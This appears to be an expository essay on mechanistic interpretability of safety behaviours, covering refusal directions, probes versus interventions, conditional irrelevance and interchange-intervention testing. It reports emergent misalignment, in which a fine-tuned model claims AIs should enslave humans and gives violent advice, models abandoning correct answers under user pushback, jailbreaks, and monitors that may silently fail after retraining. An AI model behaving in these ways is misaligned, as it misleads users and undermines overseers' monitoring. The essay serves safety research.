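# Which internal mechanisms a safety-relevant model behaviour depends on, and whether they stay stable across training runs

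## Behaviours, mechanisms and training runs

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computations inside neural networks produce their behaviour. Most of this work today is on large language models, which take in text and continue it one piece at a time. A researcher might ask why a chat model refuses to explain how to make a poison, or why a model trained to write insecure code starts recommending violence to people who asked about something else. The answer should name a mechanism, meaning the internal variables and causal links through which the network produces the behaviour.

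Explaining a behaviour by a network's internal mechanisms raises two questions. The first is which internal details the behaviour depends on, and which could differ without changing it. The second is whether the behaviour would depend on the same details if the developers trained the network again. Experiments on one network can answer the first question but not the second, and most safety research has had only one network to study. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) point out that benchmarks of jailbreaks (prompts worded to get past a model's safeguards) test a single checkpoint (one saved copy of a model's weights), yet treat the result as a property of the training data and the safety training.

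### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers. In small models the vector has hundreds of entries; in large ones it can have tens of thousands. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer contains an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP block. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer $\ell$ as two additions:

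$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the network's state after layer $\ell$, and the equations leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Since every step is an addition, the state after any layer equals the original token vectors plus everything the attention modules and MLP blocks have added so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and an early component influences a later one by adding something that the later one takes as input. The additive form also makes experiments easy to set up, because a researcher can remove or replace one component's term in the sum and let the rest of the network run.

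An attention module consists of several heads that work in parallel, and only the heads move information from one token to another. For each token, a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and the ones before it, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, averages the values using those weights, and adds the result to the current token's residual stream. The MLP block treats each token separately. It multiplies the vector into a much wider space, applies a nonlinear function to each entry there (these entries are the neurons), and multiplies the result back down:

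$$\Delta h_{\mathrm{MLP}} = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, and at temperature 1 it samples from the model's unadjusted probabilities.

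Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes on a particular input, such as the residual stream at layer 12 on the last token of a request. A single entry of the residual stream is rarely meaningful on its own. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole space, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, without changing the model's behaviour.

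Researchers therefore look for directions, which are vectors of length one in the space of activations. The projection $v^\top h$ is a single number that gives the position of an activation $h$ along a direction $v$. To find a candidate direction for refusal, one can run the model on requests it refuses and on requests it answers, average the activations in each group and subtract one average from the other. The position along this direction is a coarse variable because it summarises thousands of activations and ignores how earlier layers produced them. Researchers can safely ignore those details only if they are conditionally irrelevant, a property that needs its own definition and tests. There is good evidence that some concepts correspond to directions, but Barez and colleagues also list counterexamples. They caution that a direction which steers a model towards or away from refusal may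 not be the only representation of refusal in that model, or a complete one.

A circuit describes a network's parts and connections instead of its state. If the network is drawn as a graph, with heads, MLP blocks or directions as nodes and the flow of information as edges, a circuit is a subset of that graph said to produce a behaviour. The standard example has two attention heads. The first copies information about the previous token into each token's position. The second, called an induction head, uses that information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Two networks could share a direction and still compute it with different circuits. Earlier work had found similar directions in separately fine-tuned models, but nobody knew whether the same heads were responsible. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) started from this question in *Do Emergent Misalignment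 Models Share a Circuit?*

### Refusal and emergent misalignment as numbers

A behaviour is safety-relevant if it affects how much harm a model does or helps others do. Refusal is the clearest example. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and a jailbreak succeeds when the model complies anyway.

Emergent misalignment is broad misalignment that results from fine-tuning a model on a narrow task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose answers all contained undisclosed security holes. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also asserted that AIs should enslave humans and gave violent advice to users who asked harmless questions. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, 20% of its answers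 were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause this broader misalignment, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching.

Broad hostility and compliance with harmful requests can occur separately, so an explanation of one does not explain the other. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models to stop refusing, and those models complied with harmful requests without becoming broadly hostile, while the insecure-code models usually still refused explicit harmful requests.

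Researchers need a numerical measure of either behaviour before they can explain it. A behaviour depends on an internal detail if changing the detail changes the behaviour, and that claim is meaningful only if the behaviour is measured by a quantity that can go up or down. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) make the related point in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that an internal part helps explain a system only once researchers have shown its effect on what the whole system does.

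A single response per prompt is a poor measure of a model's behaviour. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four chat models on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of temperature and sampling seed. Depending on the model, the verdict (refusal, partial answer or compliance) varied across these combinations for 18% to 28% of the prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response agreed with the majority verdict only 92.5% of the time. These errors partly cancel when results are averaged over many prompts, but not when two models are compared prompt by prompt. The usual remedy is to sample many responses to each prompt and record the share that comply. Chang and colleagues sampled 20 responses per prompt and calculated the share of coherent responses that were not refusals. They kept each model's rate for every prompt, since two models can comply equally often but on different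 prompts.

Measuring emergent misalignment also requires a judge, because no simple test separates a hostile answer from a blunt one. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, GPT-4o rates each answer to eight open-ended questions from 0 to 100 for harm, and a similar judge filters out incoherent answers. Haseeb and Tahir count an answer as misaligned if the judge gives it less than 30 for alignment and 70 or more for coherence. They also use a measure that needs no judge at evaluation time, in which they fix one aligned and one misaligned answer for each prompt and compare the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to each. This preference score takes little compute and varies smoothly, but it does not directly estimate how often the model would write a misaligned answer on its own.

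The resulting figure depends on the prompts and the judge as well as the model. Haseeb and Tahir's model fine-tuned on harmful medical advice gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time on 168 prompts and 38.9% of the time on a different set of nine. Betley and colleagues raised the rate in their insecure-code models by asking for answers in the form of Python code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a handful of good examples at first seemed enough to undo the misalignment almost at once, but it traces most of that effect to the length of the training responses. Anyone who compares mechanisms across models should choose the prompts, sampling and judge first and keep them constant, because a change in the measure can be mistaken for a change in the mechanism.

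### How two models can differ

Developers build a chat model in stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and someone may later fine-tune it again on a narrower set of examples. At every stage, a number called the seed fixes the run's random choices. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, identifies a model by its architecture, initial weights and training data. For safety-relevant behaviour, separating pretraining from post-training also helps, because each can vary independently.

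| What differs | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training seed | Base model and post-training data | Chang and colleagues gave one base model the same safety examples in different orders |
| Pretraining seed | Architecture, data recipe and post-training data | Chang and colleagues used three base models per data recipe, with different initial weights and data order |
| Data recipe | Architecture and post-training data | Chang and colleagues compared 25 pretraining corpora with different sources, filtering and mixing |
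| Fine-tuning data | The model before fine-tuning | Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned one Qwen model on harmful medical, financial or sports advice |
| Architecture | Sometimes the pretraining data | Trott compared Pythia models of four sizes, all trained on the same text |

Two pretraining runs with the same seed can still end in different weights, because graphics processors can carry out the same arithmetic in slightly different ways. Chang and colleagues reran one of their base models twice with its original seed to see how much this matters.

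How two models' internals can be compared also depends on how their training runs differ. Two fine-tunes of one model start from the same weights, so head 4 of layer 21 in one has an obvious counterpart in the other. This isn't true of two separate pretraining runs because, as Trott observes, a head's position within its layer is arbitrary, so the head with a given number need not do the same job in both runs.

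Whether mechanisms stay stable matters to anyone who builds a tool on a single checkpoint, such as a probe that estimates a property from activations, a monitor that runs such a probe while the model is in use, or an edit that removes a behaviour by altering activations or weights. Developers replace checkpoints, sometimes with a new round of post-training and sometimes with a new base model. Barez and colleagues warn that the mechanism behind a behaviour may change with the weights while measured performance stays the same. The new model would then still pass the ordinary tests, but the monitor could be measuring something no longer related to the behaviour. The concern is credible for refusal, because a new pretraining seed changes which jailbreaks succeed far more than a new post-training seed does. If the behaviour still depends on the same mechanism after retraining, the tool needs only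 a quick check on each new model; otherwise, someone has to build and validate it again.

### Reading a property and depending on it

A probe is a small classifier, often just one direction and a threshold, that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond makes no use of the word. They pair this analogy with the interventionist account of causation from the philosophy of science, which holds that X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while everything else in the system stays fixed.

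Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal to show how a probe differs from an intervention. Let $h$ be the activations at some layer and $y$ the event that the model refuses. A probe tests whether $h$ predicts refusal, that is, whether $p(y \mid h)$ differs from $p(y)$. An intervention sets $h$ to a chosen value $\tilde h$, leaves the remaining computation intact, and compares $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$ with $p(y)$. The two tests can disagree because something earlier in the network may affect both $h$ and refusal. Suppose a layer represents that a request mentions weapons, but the model refuses most such requests for a reason computed elsewhere. A probe on that layer would predict refusal well, but altering the layer would not change whether the model refuses. Even a successful intervention shows only that intervening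 at that layer changes refusal under the conditions tested. Joshi and colleagues do not accept it as proof that the mechanism is the only one, or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks.

In experiments, intervening on a direction learned by a probe sometimes changes behaviour as expected and sometimes does not. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes two probes on the same layer with nearly identical accuracy, one for eagerness to use tools and one for willingness to take risks. Pushing activations along the tool-use direction shifted behaviour as intended. Pushing them along the risk direction only suppressed behaviour, although the probe explained about 80% of the variance in its labels. The risk direction therefore affects behaviour but does not control what the probe predicts. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing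 a direction that a probe had learned for the truth of statements flipped the model's behaviour on 18.1% of them, compared with 0.7% for randomly chosen features.

How well a direction predicts a behaviour may help indicate whether the behaviour depends on it. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied models that give a correct answer and then drop it when the user objects. In each of eight models, they looked for a direction that separates cases where the model gives way from cases where it holds firm. They decided in advance that the direction had to rank a case of giving way above a case of holding firm at least 70% of the time. The direction in Qwen2.5-7B scored 78%, and removing it from the residual stream at every layer cut the rate of abandoned correct answers by 4.8 percentage points. The direction in Llama-3.1-8B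 barely passed, at 71%, and the one in Qwen2.5-1.5B failed. Removing the direction had no detectable effect in either model.

The 95% interval for the small Qwen model runs from a fall of 5.9 points to a rise of 2.1, so it does not rule out an effect as large as the one in the 7B model. The Llama interval, from a fall of 2.0 points to a rise of 4.8, does exclude an effect of that size. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the direction that predicts the reversals eliminated only about a quarter of them, so most of the behaviour there depends on something else.

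## Deciding which internal details can be left out

Explaining refusal by the position of the activations along one direction leaves out nearly everything the network computed to reach that position. Most sciences leave out detail in the same way. An ecologist explains a fall in the number of rabbits by a rise in the number of foxes, without recording where each fox was. Philosophers of science have tried to work out when such an omission is harmless and when it hides part of the cause. Of their accounts, the interventionist view of causation described earlier applies most directly to neural networks. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it as the basis for causal abstraction, the relation that holds when a simpler causal model predicts what interventions on a network will do.

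### What makes a cause a good explanation

Woodward's *Explanatory autonomy* (2018) starts from a deliberately weak test for causation. A variable $X$ causes a variable $Y$ in background circumstances $B$ if and only if some intervention that changes the value of $X$ in $B$ would change the value of $Y$.

A component passes Woodward's test for being a cause of refusal if switching it between just one pair of values changes whether the model refuses. A great many parts of a network will pass, because a large enough change to almost any attention head's output can disrupt what the model writes. Woodward therefore adds criteria for comparing the causes that pass, of which proportionality and stability matter here.

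Proportionality concerns how much of the dependence an explanation captures. In the standard example, from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon has learned to peck at targets of any shade of red and at nothing else. It sees a scarlet target and pecks. The scarlet colour caused the pecking, since a blue target would have prevented it, but someone who knew only this would not know that the pigeon also pecks at crimson. "The target was red" is the better explanation because it captures that dependence too. Woodward's current version of the criterion, labelled P\*, compares explanations of the same outcome that all pass the minimal test. Other things being equal, the better explanation more fully represents what the outcome depends on, without implying dependencies that do not exist.

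A causal relationship is stable if it continues to hold when background conditions change. *Stability, Breadth and Guidance* (Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo, 2018) shows that a causal claim can become more stable in two ways, called breadth and guidance. A claim gains breadth when it holds in more circumstances. If a gene makes its carriers take risks, "the gene causes risk-taking" is broader than "the gene causes bungee-jumping", which fails wherever there is nowhere to jump. A claim gains guidance when it states a condition that was left out. "High low-density cholesterol causes heart disease" provides more guidance than "high cholesterol causes heart disease", although it covers no additional cases of heart disease. A claim that some direction controls refusal "for requests in English" could likewise be more stable than the unqualified claim because it states a condition.

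### Conditional irrelevance

A researcher who wants to replace thousands of activations with one number needs to know that the activations have no further influence once that number is fixed. Woodward calls this conditional irrelevance. Let $u$ stand for the fine details, let $V = g(u)$ be the coarse variable computed from them, and let $E$ be the outcome. The details $u$ are conditionally irrelevant to $E$ given $V$ if three conditions hold:

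1. Some intervention on $V$ changes $E$.
2. Some intervention on $u$ changes $E$.
3. Interventions that set $u$ to different values but leave $V$ the same never change $E$. In symbols, for all settings $a$ and $a'$,

$$g(a) = g(a') \;\Rightarrow\; p(E \mid do(u := a)) = p(E \mid do(u := a')).$$

The second condition excludes details that never affect the outcome, such as a neuron whose output nothing uses. Woodward is interested in details that do affect the outcome, but only through the coarse variable. For example, the positions and speeds of the molecules in a gas affect how the gas behaves, but once its temperature, pressure and volume are fixed, further differences between the molecules have almost no effect on its large-scale behaviour.

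Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn’t physics matter more?*, expresses the same idea with ordinary conditional probabilities. A fine-grained fact $b$ is relevant to an outcome $A$ if $P(A \mid b) > P(A)$, and irrelevant given a coarse fact $B$ if $P(A \mid B, b) = P(A \mid B)$. Estimates of these probabilities from recorded activations have the same weakness as a probe. If two components always produce equal outputs on the recorded prompts, their sum determines both outputs, so neither output can improve a prediction that already uses the sum, even if either component also affects the response by another route. Only an intervention that makes the outputs differ, as Woodward's definition requires, can reveal such a route.

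### An example with two components

Suppose two attention heads write along a refusal direction. The first contributes $u_1$, the second contributes $u_2$, and the position along the direction is $V = u_1 + u_2$. The model refuses when $V$ is greater than 1.

When $u_1 = 1.5$ and $u_2 = 0.5$, $V = 2$ and the model refuses. Lowering $u_1$ to 0.2 while leaving $u_2$ alone reduces $V$ to 0.7, and the model complies. So $u_1$ is a cause of refusal, and so is $u_2$. But if $V$ stays at 2, it makes no difference how the two heads divide it, as the fourth column of the table shows. The last column shows a second network, in which a later component also takes $u_1$ as a direct input and pushes against refusal.

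| $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $V$ | Refuses when $V > 1$ | Refuses when $V - 0.8u_1 > 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | Yes | No (0.8) |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | No | No (0.54) |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes | No (0.4) |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes | Yes (1.2) |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes (2) |

In the second network, $V = 2$ is not enough to predict the response. The model complies if the first head contributed all of $V$ and refuses if the second head did. The split between the heads is therefore no longer conditionally irrelevant, although $V$ still affects refusal.

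To test for this, a researcher can either raise $u_1$ and lower $u_2$ by the same amount, which keeps $V$ constant, or change $u_1$ alone and reset the position along the direction to its old value after both heads have written. If the response changes in either test, something other than $V$ carries the influence of $u_1$. Steering experiments only push the activations along the direction, which tests the first condition in the definition but not the third, so steering could work well in both of these networks.

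A later component could single out $u_1$ even though everything in the residual stream is added together. The first head may sit in an earlier layer than the second, so that another component reads its output before the second head has written anything. The first head may also write a copy of its signal along a different direction, where the second head does not interfere with it.

After this failure, the researcher can sometimes still avoid returning to the full details. In the second network, $V - 0.8u_1$ is the same as $0.2u_1 + u_2$, and given this new sum, the split between the heads is again irrelevant. The original coarse variable $V$ weighted the heads wrongly. If no single sum works, the researcher can keep $V$ and add $u_1$ as a second variable. This doesn't reduce the number of variables when there are two heads, but if there are forty and only one has a separate route to the response,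 it replaces forty numbers with two.

### When only some details matter

Philosophers call a higher-level explanation autonomous if it does not need the lower-level details. Robertson argues that debates about autonomy have often treated it as all or nothing, when in most real cases some details matter and others do not. On her account, an outcome is always autonomous from particular details, given a particular coarse fact. The same outcome may not be autonomous from other details, and a closely related outcome may not be autonomous at all. For example, evolutionary biology does not need quantum mechanics to explain why European robins migrate, but an explanation of how they navigate does.

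Conditional irrelevance can also hold with exceptions. Robertson's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Some patterns, called gliders, travel diagonally across the grid at a steady speed. A glider's present position is enough to predict its later position, whatever the rest of the grid looks like, unless debris hits it. One can handle such exceptions by adding a background condition, here that the glider's path is clear.

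The two-head example can have exceptions of this kind. Suppose the direct influence of $u_1$ is weak, so that the model refuses when $V - 0.1u_1 > 1$. For a request that the model clearly refuses, such as one with $V = 2$, the split matters only if $u_1$ reaches 10, which may never happen on real prompts. For a borderline request with $V = 1.05$, raising $u_1$ from 0.3 to 0.9 turns a refusal into compliance.

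Woodward allows for weaker forms of conditional irrelevance that hold for almost all values of the details, or for the values most likely to occur. This standard is sensible for gases, where the rare arrangements of molecules that break a gas law arise only by chance. It is risky for refusal, because people who write jailbreaks deliberately search for the rare activations that break a safeguard, and they could exploit a detail that is irrelevant on 99.9% of ordinary requests.

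Adding background conditions does not make every coarse variable adequate. Total cholesterol, like $V$, is a sum, in this case of low-density and high-density cholesterol. It correlates with heart disease, but low-density cholesterol promotes the disease and high-density cholesterol inhibits it, so the same total can be dangerous or harmless depending on the proportions of the two. Robertson contrasts this with a pigeon that pecks at red targets except when the light has a wavelength of exactly 653 nanometres. Excluding that one wavelength makes "red" an adequate variable. No similar exclusion works for total cholesterol, so an explanation has to treat the two kinds separately.

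### Multiple realizability

If the split between $u_1$ and $u_2$ is irrelevant given $V$, then many different arrangements of the heads do the same job. This is a case of multiple realizability, in which different underlying arrangements can produce the same function or coarse state. The idea goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who argued in the 1960s that animals with very different nervous systems could all be in pain, so pain could not be identical to one type of brain state. In 1974, Jerry Fodor extended the argument to the special sciences, which are all the sciences except fundamental physics. For example, money can be coins, paper or ledger entries, and we can state laws about money without specifying which.

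The survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* discusses Putnam's example of a square peg that fails to fit through a round hole. The shapes of the peg and the hole explain the failure. The other physical details are irrelevant, because any configuration of the peg and the board with the same shapes would have given the same result.

Fodor argued that multiple realizability shows the special sciences are not reducible to physics. Robertson's version of autonomy does not depend on irreducibility. Physicists can derive the temperature of a gas from the motion of its molecules, but once the temperature is fixed, the exact motion is irrelevant to whether water boils. Similarly, a researcher may know exactly how every head contributes to $V$ and still be justified in leaving the individual contributions out of an explanation of refusal.

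Woodward points out that multiple realizability is a much weaker property than conditional irrelevance. Multiple realizability requires only that at least two arrangements produce the same coarse state, while conditional irrelevance requires that every arrangement producing that state has the same effect on the outcome. The second network in the table has only the weaker property, because contributions of (2, 0) and (0, 2) both give $V = 2$, but the model complies in one case and refuses in the other.

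If different heads write to the refusal direction in two separately trained models, training can produce the same coarse state in more than one way. This doesn't show that the heads can be left out of the explanation in either model, because the heads in one model may also affect its behaviour through a second path that the other model lacks. Conditional irrelevance is a property of a particular network, so researchers have to test for it in each one. Some people also think multiple realizability limits what mechanistic explanations can contribute to AI safety, but that conclusion depends on how many rival explanations fit a single network.

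### Franklin-Hall's objection

The criteria above compare explanations but put few limits on which variables an explanation may use. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that this undermines the criteria, because with suitably chosen variables, both a far too detailed explanation and an almost empty one can satisfy them.

She objects to an earlier version of proportionality, which required the values of the cause and the effect to match one to one. If the cause variable has only two values, scarlet and cyan, and the pigeon pecks at scarlet but not at cyan, the match is perfect, and the criterion gives no reason to prefer "red" to "scarlet". The same problem arises for any outcome, because one can describe the actual state in as much detail as one likes and contrast it with any other detailed state that would have changed the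 outcome.

In a common interpretability experiment, a researcher replaces the activations from one harmful request with those from one harmless request, and the model stops refusing. This comparison of two fully specified states establishes a cause by Woodward's minimal test, but it doesn't show which differences between the states mattered or what effect any third state would have.

Franklin-Hall shows that requiring the cause variable to cover every way in which the outcome could come about makes explanations too broad. The pigeon might also peck if someone fed it, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum with electricity. Under this requirement, the best explanation of its pecking would be that it saw a red target, received food, felt a tickle or underwent electrical stimulation, which hardly explains what happened. The equivalent for a language model would be "its activations were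 in one of the states that lead to refusal", which is true of every refusal and identifies no mechanism.

Requiring stability does not rule out a long list of causes. Such a list needs many background conditions, but one can write each of them into the variable itself. For instance, the red target works only in the light, and the food may work only if the pigeon can smell it. A variable that includes all such conditions covers every case and holds in all circumstances, but it is even less informative than the original list.

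Woodward's reformulated criterion P\* answers the part of the objection about excessive detail. It compares explanations by how much of the real dependence they represent, and a variable limited to scarlet and cyan omits every other colour. It also drops the one-to-one requirement, which was unreasonable because a good causal law can assign the same effect to two different causes.

Woodward answers the charge of emptiness by arguing that red targets, food and tickling are distinct variables and should stay separate. They can occur in any combination, and an experimenter can block one route without affecting the others, for example by blindfolding the pigeon. A single variable combining all three cannot represent the effect of blocking one route, so by P\* it is worse than separate variables.

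This reply does not rule out $V$, even though $V$ also combines distinct contributions, $u_1$ and $u_2$. $V$ alone is not enough to predict what happens when a researcher switches off one head and leaves the other running. But $V$ is a state that the network actually passes through. Both heads write to it, later layers use it, and a researcher can set it directly without touching either head. A causal diagram can show $u_1$ and $u_2$ leading into $V$, and $V$ leading to refusal, without losing the separate routes. A researcher cannot set "one of the states that lead to refusal" in the same way, because there are countless ways to put a network into such a state.

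*Proportionality in Causation, Part II* notes that Woodward's approach needs precise criteria for what counts as one intervention or one pathway. A network's architecture helps set these criteria, but it does not determine whether the variables should be attention heads, neurons or directions.

Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, gives another reason to reject the long list when the question is about a single event. Interventionists hold that an explanation should identify changes that would have prevented the outcome. Listing a tickle among the possible causes suggests that stopping the tickle might have prevented the peck, but nobody tickled the pigeon. Similarly, if only the first head contributed to a particular refusal, citing "either head" suggests that editing the second might have prevented it, when that edit would have changed nothing. Blanchard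 accepts the long list when the question is why pigeons peck in general, and a researcher who wants to know all the routes by which a model refuses should want it too.

P\* permits coarse variables but does not require them, so it does not rule out excessive detail. A complete table of which shades make the pigeon peck satisfies P\* as well as the single word "red" does. Woodward's main reason for using coarse explanations is that people usually cannot produce the detailed ones. For example, nobody can derive the behaviour of the stock market from particle physics.

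That reason is much weaker for neural networks. Geiger and colleagues note that only computing power limits how closely researchers can observe and manipulate them. All the weights are available, and running the model derives its output from them. Woodward even allows that a derivation can count as an explanation when humans can't follow it. The account therefore supports the claim that $V$ explains refusal no worse than the full computation does, but not that $V$ explains it better. That is enough for someone building a monitor that measures $V$, as long as the omitted details really are irrelevant.

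### What an irrelevance claim has to specify

The claim "the split between the heads doesn't matter" is too vague to test. Any such claim needs to specify the outcome, the range of inputs and the interventions it covers, because changing any of them can make an irrelevant detail relevant.

A detail that makes no difference to one outcome may determine another. Temperature and pressure account for much of what a gas does, but Woodward notes that explaining its specific heat (how much energy it takes to warm it) requires quantum mechanics. Suppose the first head responds to requests about weapons and the second to requests about self-harm. The model refuses both when $V = 2$, so the split doesn't affect whether it refuses. But if the model adds a helpline number only when the second head is active, the split affects what the refusal says.

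The range of inputs matters because a weak second path may have no effect until $V$ is close to the threshold. A test on blatantly harmful requests could therefore miss a path that a test on jailbreaks could find. The choice of intervention also matters, because exchanging the heads' outputs between ordinary prompts keeps $u_1$ within its usual range, while forcing $u_1$ to 12 would expose the weak path even at $V = 2$.

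A usable claim might be that, if the position along this direction after layer 14 stays the same, it makes no difference to whether the model refuses how much each earlier head contributed to that position. The claim would be limited to single-turn requests in English, and to swaps of the heads' outputs between such requests that keep the position fixed. Another researcher could check it, and would know that it does not cover translated prompts, deleted heads or models from other training runs.

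## Testing a proposed explanation by swapping internal states

To show that an internal detail is irrelevant to a behaviour, a researcher has to change the detail and check that the behaviour stays the same. The usual tool is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on one input, called the base, but replaces part of its internal state with the state that part had on a second input, called the source. The rest of the computation then continues from the altered state. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that other papers call this operation activation patching or resampling ablation.

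Swapping states is a quick way to find parts of a network that affect its output. Causal abstraction is more demanding because the researcher must first write down a simpler causal model, which must then predict the result of every swap.

### From an explanation to a prediction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define a causal model as a set of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism that computes each variable from the others. A neural network fits this definition, with activations as its variables, and so does a three-line program. The test has four steps:

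1. Write the explanation as a small causal model $\mathcal{H}$, the high-level model.
2. Align each variable of $\mathcal{H}$ with a part of the network $\mathcal{L}$.
3. Pick a base and a source, and make the same swap in both models.
4. Compare the network's output with the output of $\mathcal{H}$.

An alignment consists of a partition $\Pi$ and a family of maps $\pi$. The partition divides the network's variables into non-overlapping groups. Each high-level variable $X$ has a non-empty group $\Pi_X$, and a leftover group, possibly empty, contains the variables the explanation ignores. The map $\pi_X$ translates states of $\Pi_X$ into values of $X$. The map can be undefined for some states, but every value of $X$ must correspond to at least one state. In the earlier example of two heads that write to a refusal direction, the group for $V$ is $\{u_1, u_2\}$ and the map is $\pi_V(u_1, u_2)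 = u_1 + u_2$.

Together, these maps give a translation $\tau$ from complete states of the network to complete states of $\mathcal{H}$, and a translation $\omega$ from interventions on the network to interventions on $\mathcal{H}$. The high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network under the alignment if, for every intervention $i$ that has a high-level counterpart,

$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}).$$

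Here $\mathrm{Solve}$ gives the values of all the variables once the model has run. The equation requires that intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same values as translating the intervention and then running $\mathcal{H}$ with it.

If two states of a group translate to the same value, they count as the same high-level intervention, so they must have the same high-level effect. Constructive abstraction therefore guarantees the third condition in Woodward's definition of conditional irrelevance. The earlier network in which $u_1$ had a second route to the response fails the test because it violates this condition.

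Researchers rarely know the map for an intermediate variable in advance, but they can run interchange interventions without it by specifying the groups and how to translate the inputs. If a swap sets $\Pi_X$ to the state it had on source $s$, then $X$ is set to the value it has in $\mathcal{H}$ on the same source. This can lead to a contradiction, because two inputs may put the group in the same state while $X$ has different values. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that the abstraction does not hold in that case.

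Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of swaps for which the two outputs match:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim P}\big[\mathbb{1}[\mathrm{out}(\tau(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{out}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})]\big].$$

$P$ is the probability distribution from which the researcher draws the swaps. If the base and the source are always the same input, no swap changes anything, and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

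### An example with 64 swaps

Suppose a network takes three binary inputs and computes $y = (a \text{ AND } b) \text{ OR } c$. The hypothesis is that one neuron, $N$, stores $a \text{ AND } b$. The high-level model represents this hypothesis with one intermediate variable, $V = a \text{ AND } b$, which is aligned with $N$, and it outputs $V \text{ OR } c$.

Suppose $N$ stores only $a$, and $b$ enters later through a separate path, so the network computes $(N \text{ AND } b) \text{ OR } c$. The network and the high-level model give the same output on all eight inputs, so ordinary accuracy is 100%.

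Suppose the base is $(a, b, c) = (0, 0, 0)$ and the source is $(1, 1, 0)$. In the high-level model, the swap changes $V$ from 0 to 1, so the predicted output is 1. In the network, the swap changes $N$ from 0 to 1, but $b$ is still 0 in the base, so the output is 0.

Writing $a_s$ for the source's value of $a$, $b_b$ for the base's value of $b$, and so on, the two outputs after a swap are:

$$\text{predicted: } (a_s \text{ AND } b_s) \text{ OR } c_b \qquad \text{actual: } (a_s \text{ AND } b_b) \text{ OR } c_b$$

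The predicted and actual outputs differ only when $c_b = 0$, $a_s = 1$ and $b_s \neq b_b$. Four bases have $c = 0$. For each of them, two sources have $a = 1$ and the opposite value of $b$. That makes 8 disagreements among the $8 \times 8 = 64$ pairs, so IIA is 56/64, or 87.5%. If the researcher changes the hypothesis so that $N$ stores $a$ and the model combines it with $b$ afterwards, all 64 predictions are correct.

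The score depends heavily on which pairs the researcher tests:

| Pairs tested | Number | Disagreements | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 64 | 8 | 87.5% |
| Base has $c = 0$ | 32 | 8 | 75% |
| The swap should change the output | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| Base has $c = 1$ | 32 | 0 | 100% |
| Base and source are the same input | 8 | 0 | 100% |

A score of 87.5% is only slightly better than the 81.25% that a neuron the network never uses would score on the same 64 pairs. Swapping that neuron's state would never change the output, and the hypothesis predicts no change for 52 of the pairs. A study that reports IIA should therefore also report the score for an unused part, or give separate scores for the swaps that should change the output.

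The contradiction described earlier also occurs here. The inputs $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 0)$ both set $N$ to 1, but $V$ is 1 on the first and 0 on the second. In this small network, that alone refutes the hypothesis. In a language model, two prompts almost never produce exactly the same activations, so researchers have to use swaps.

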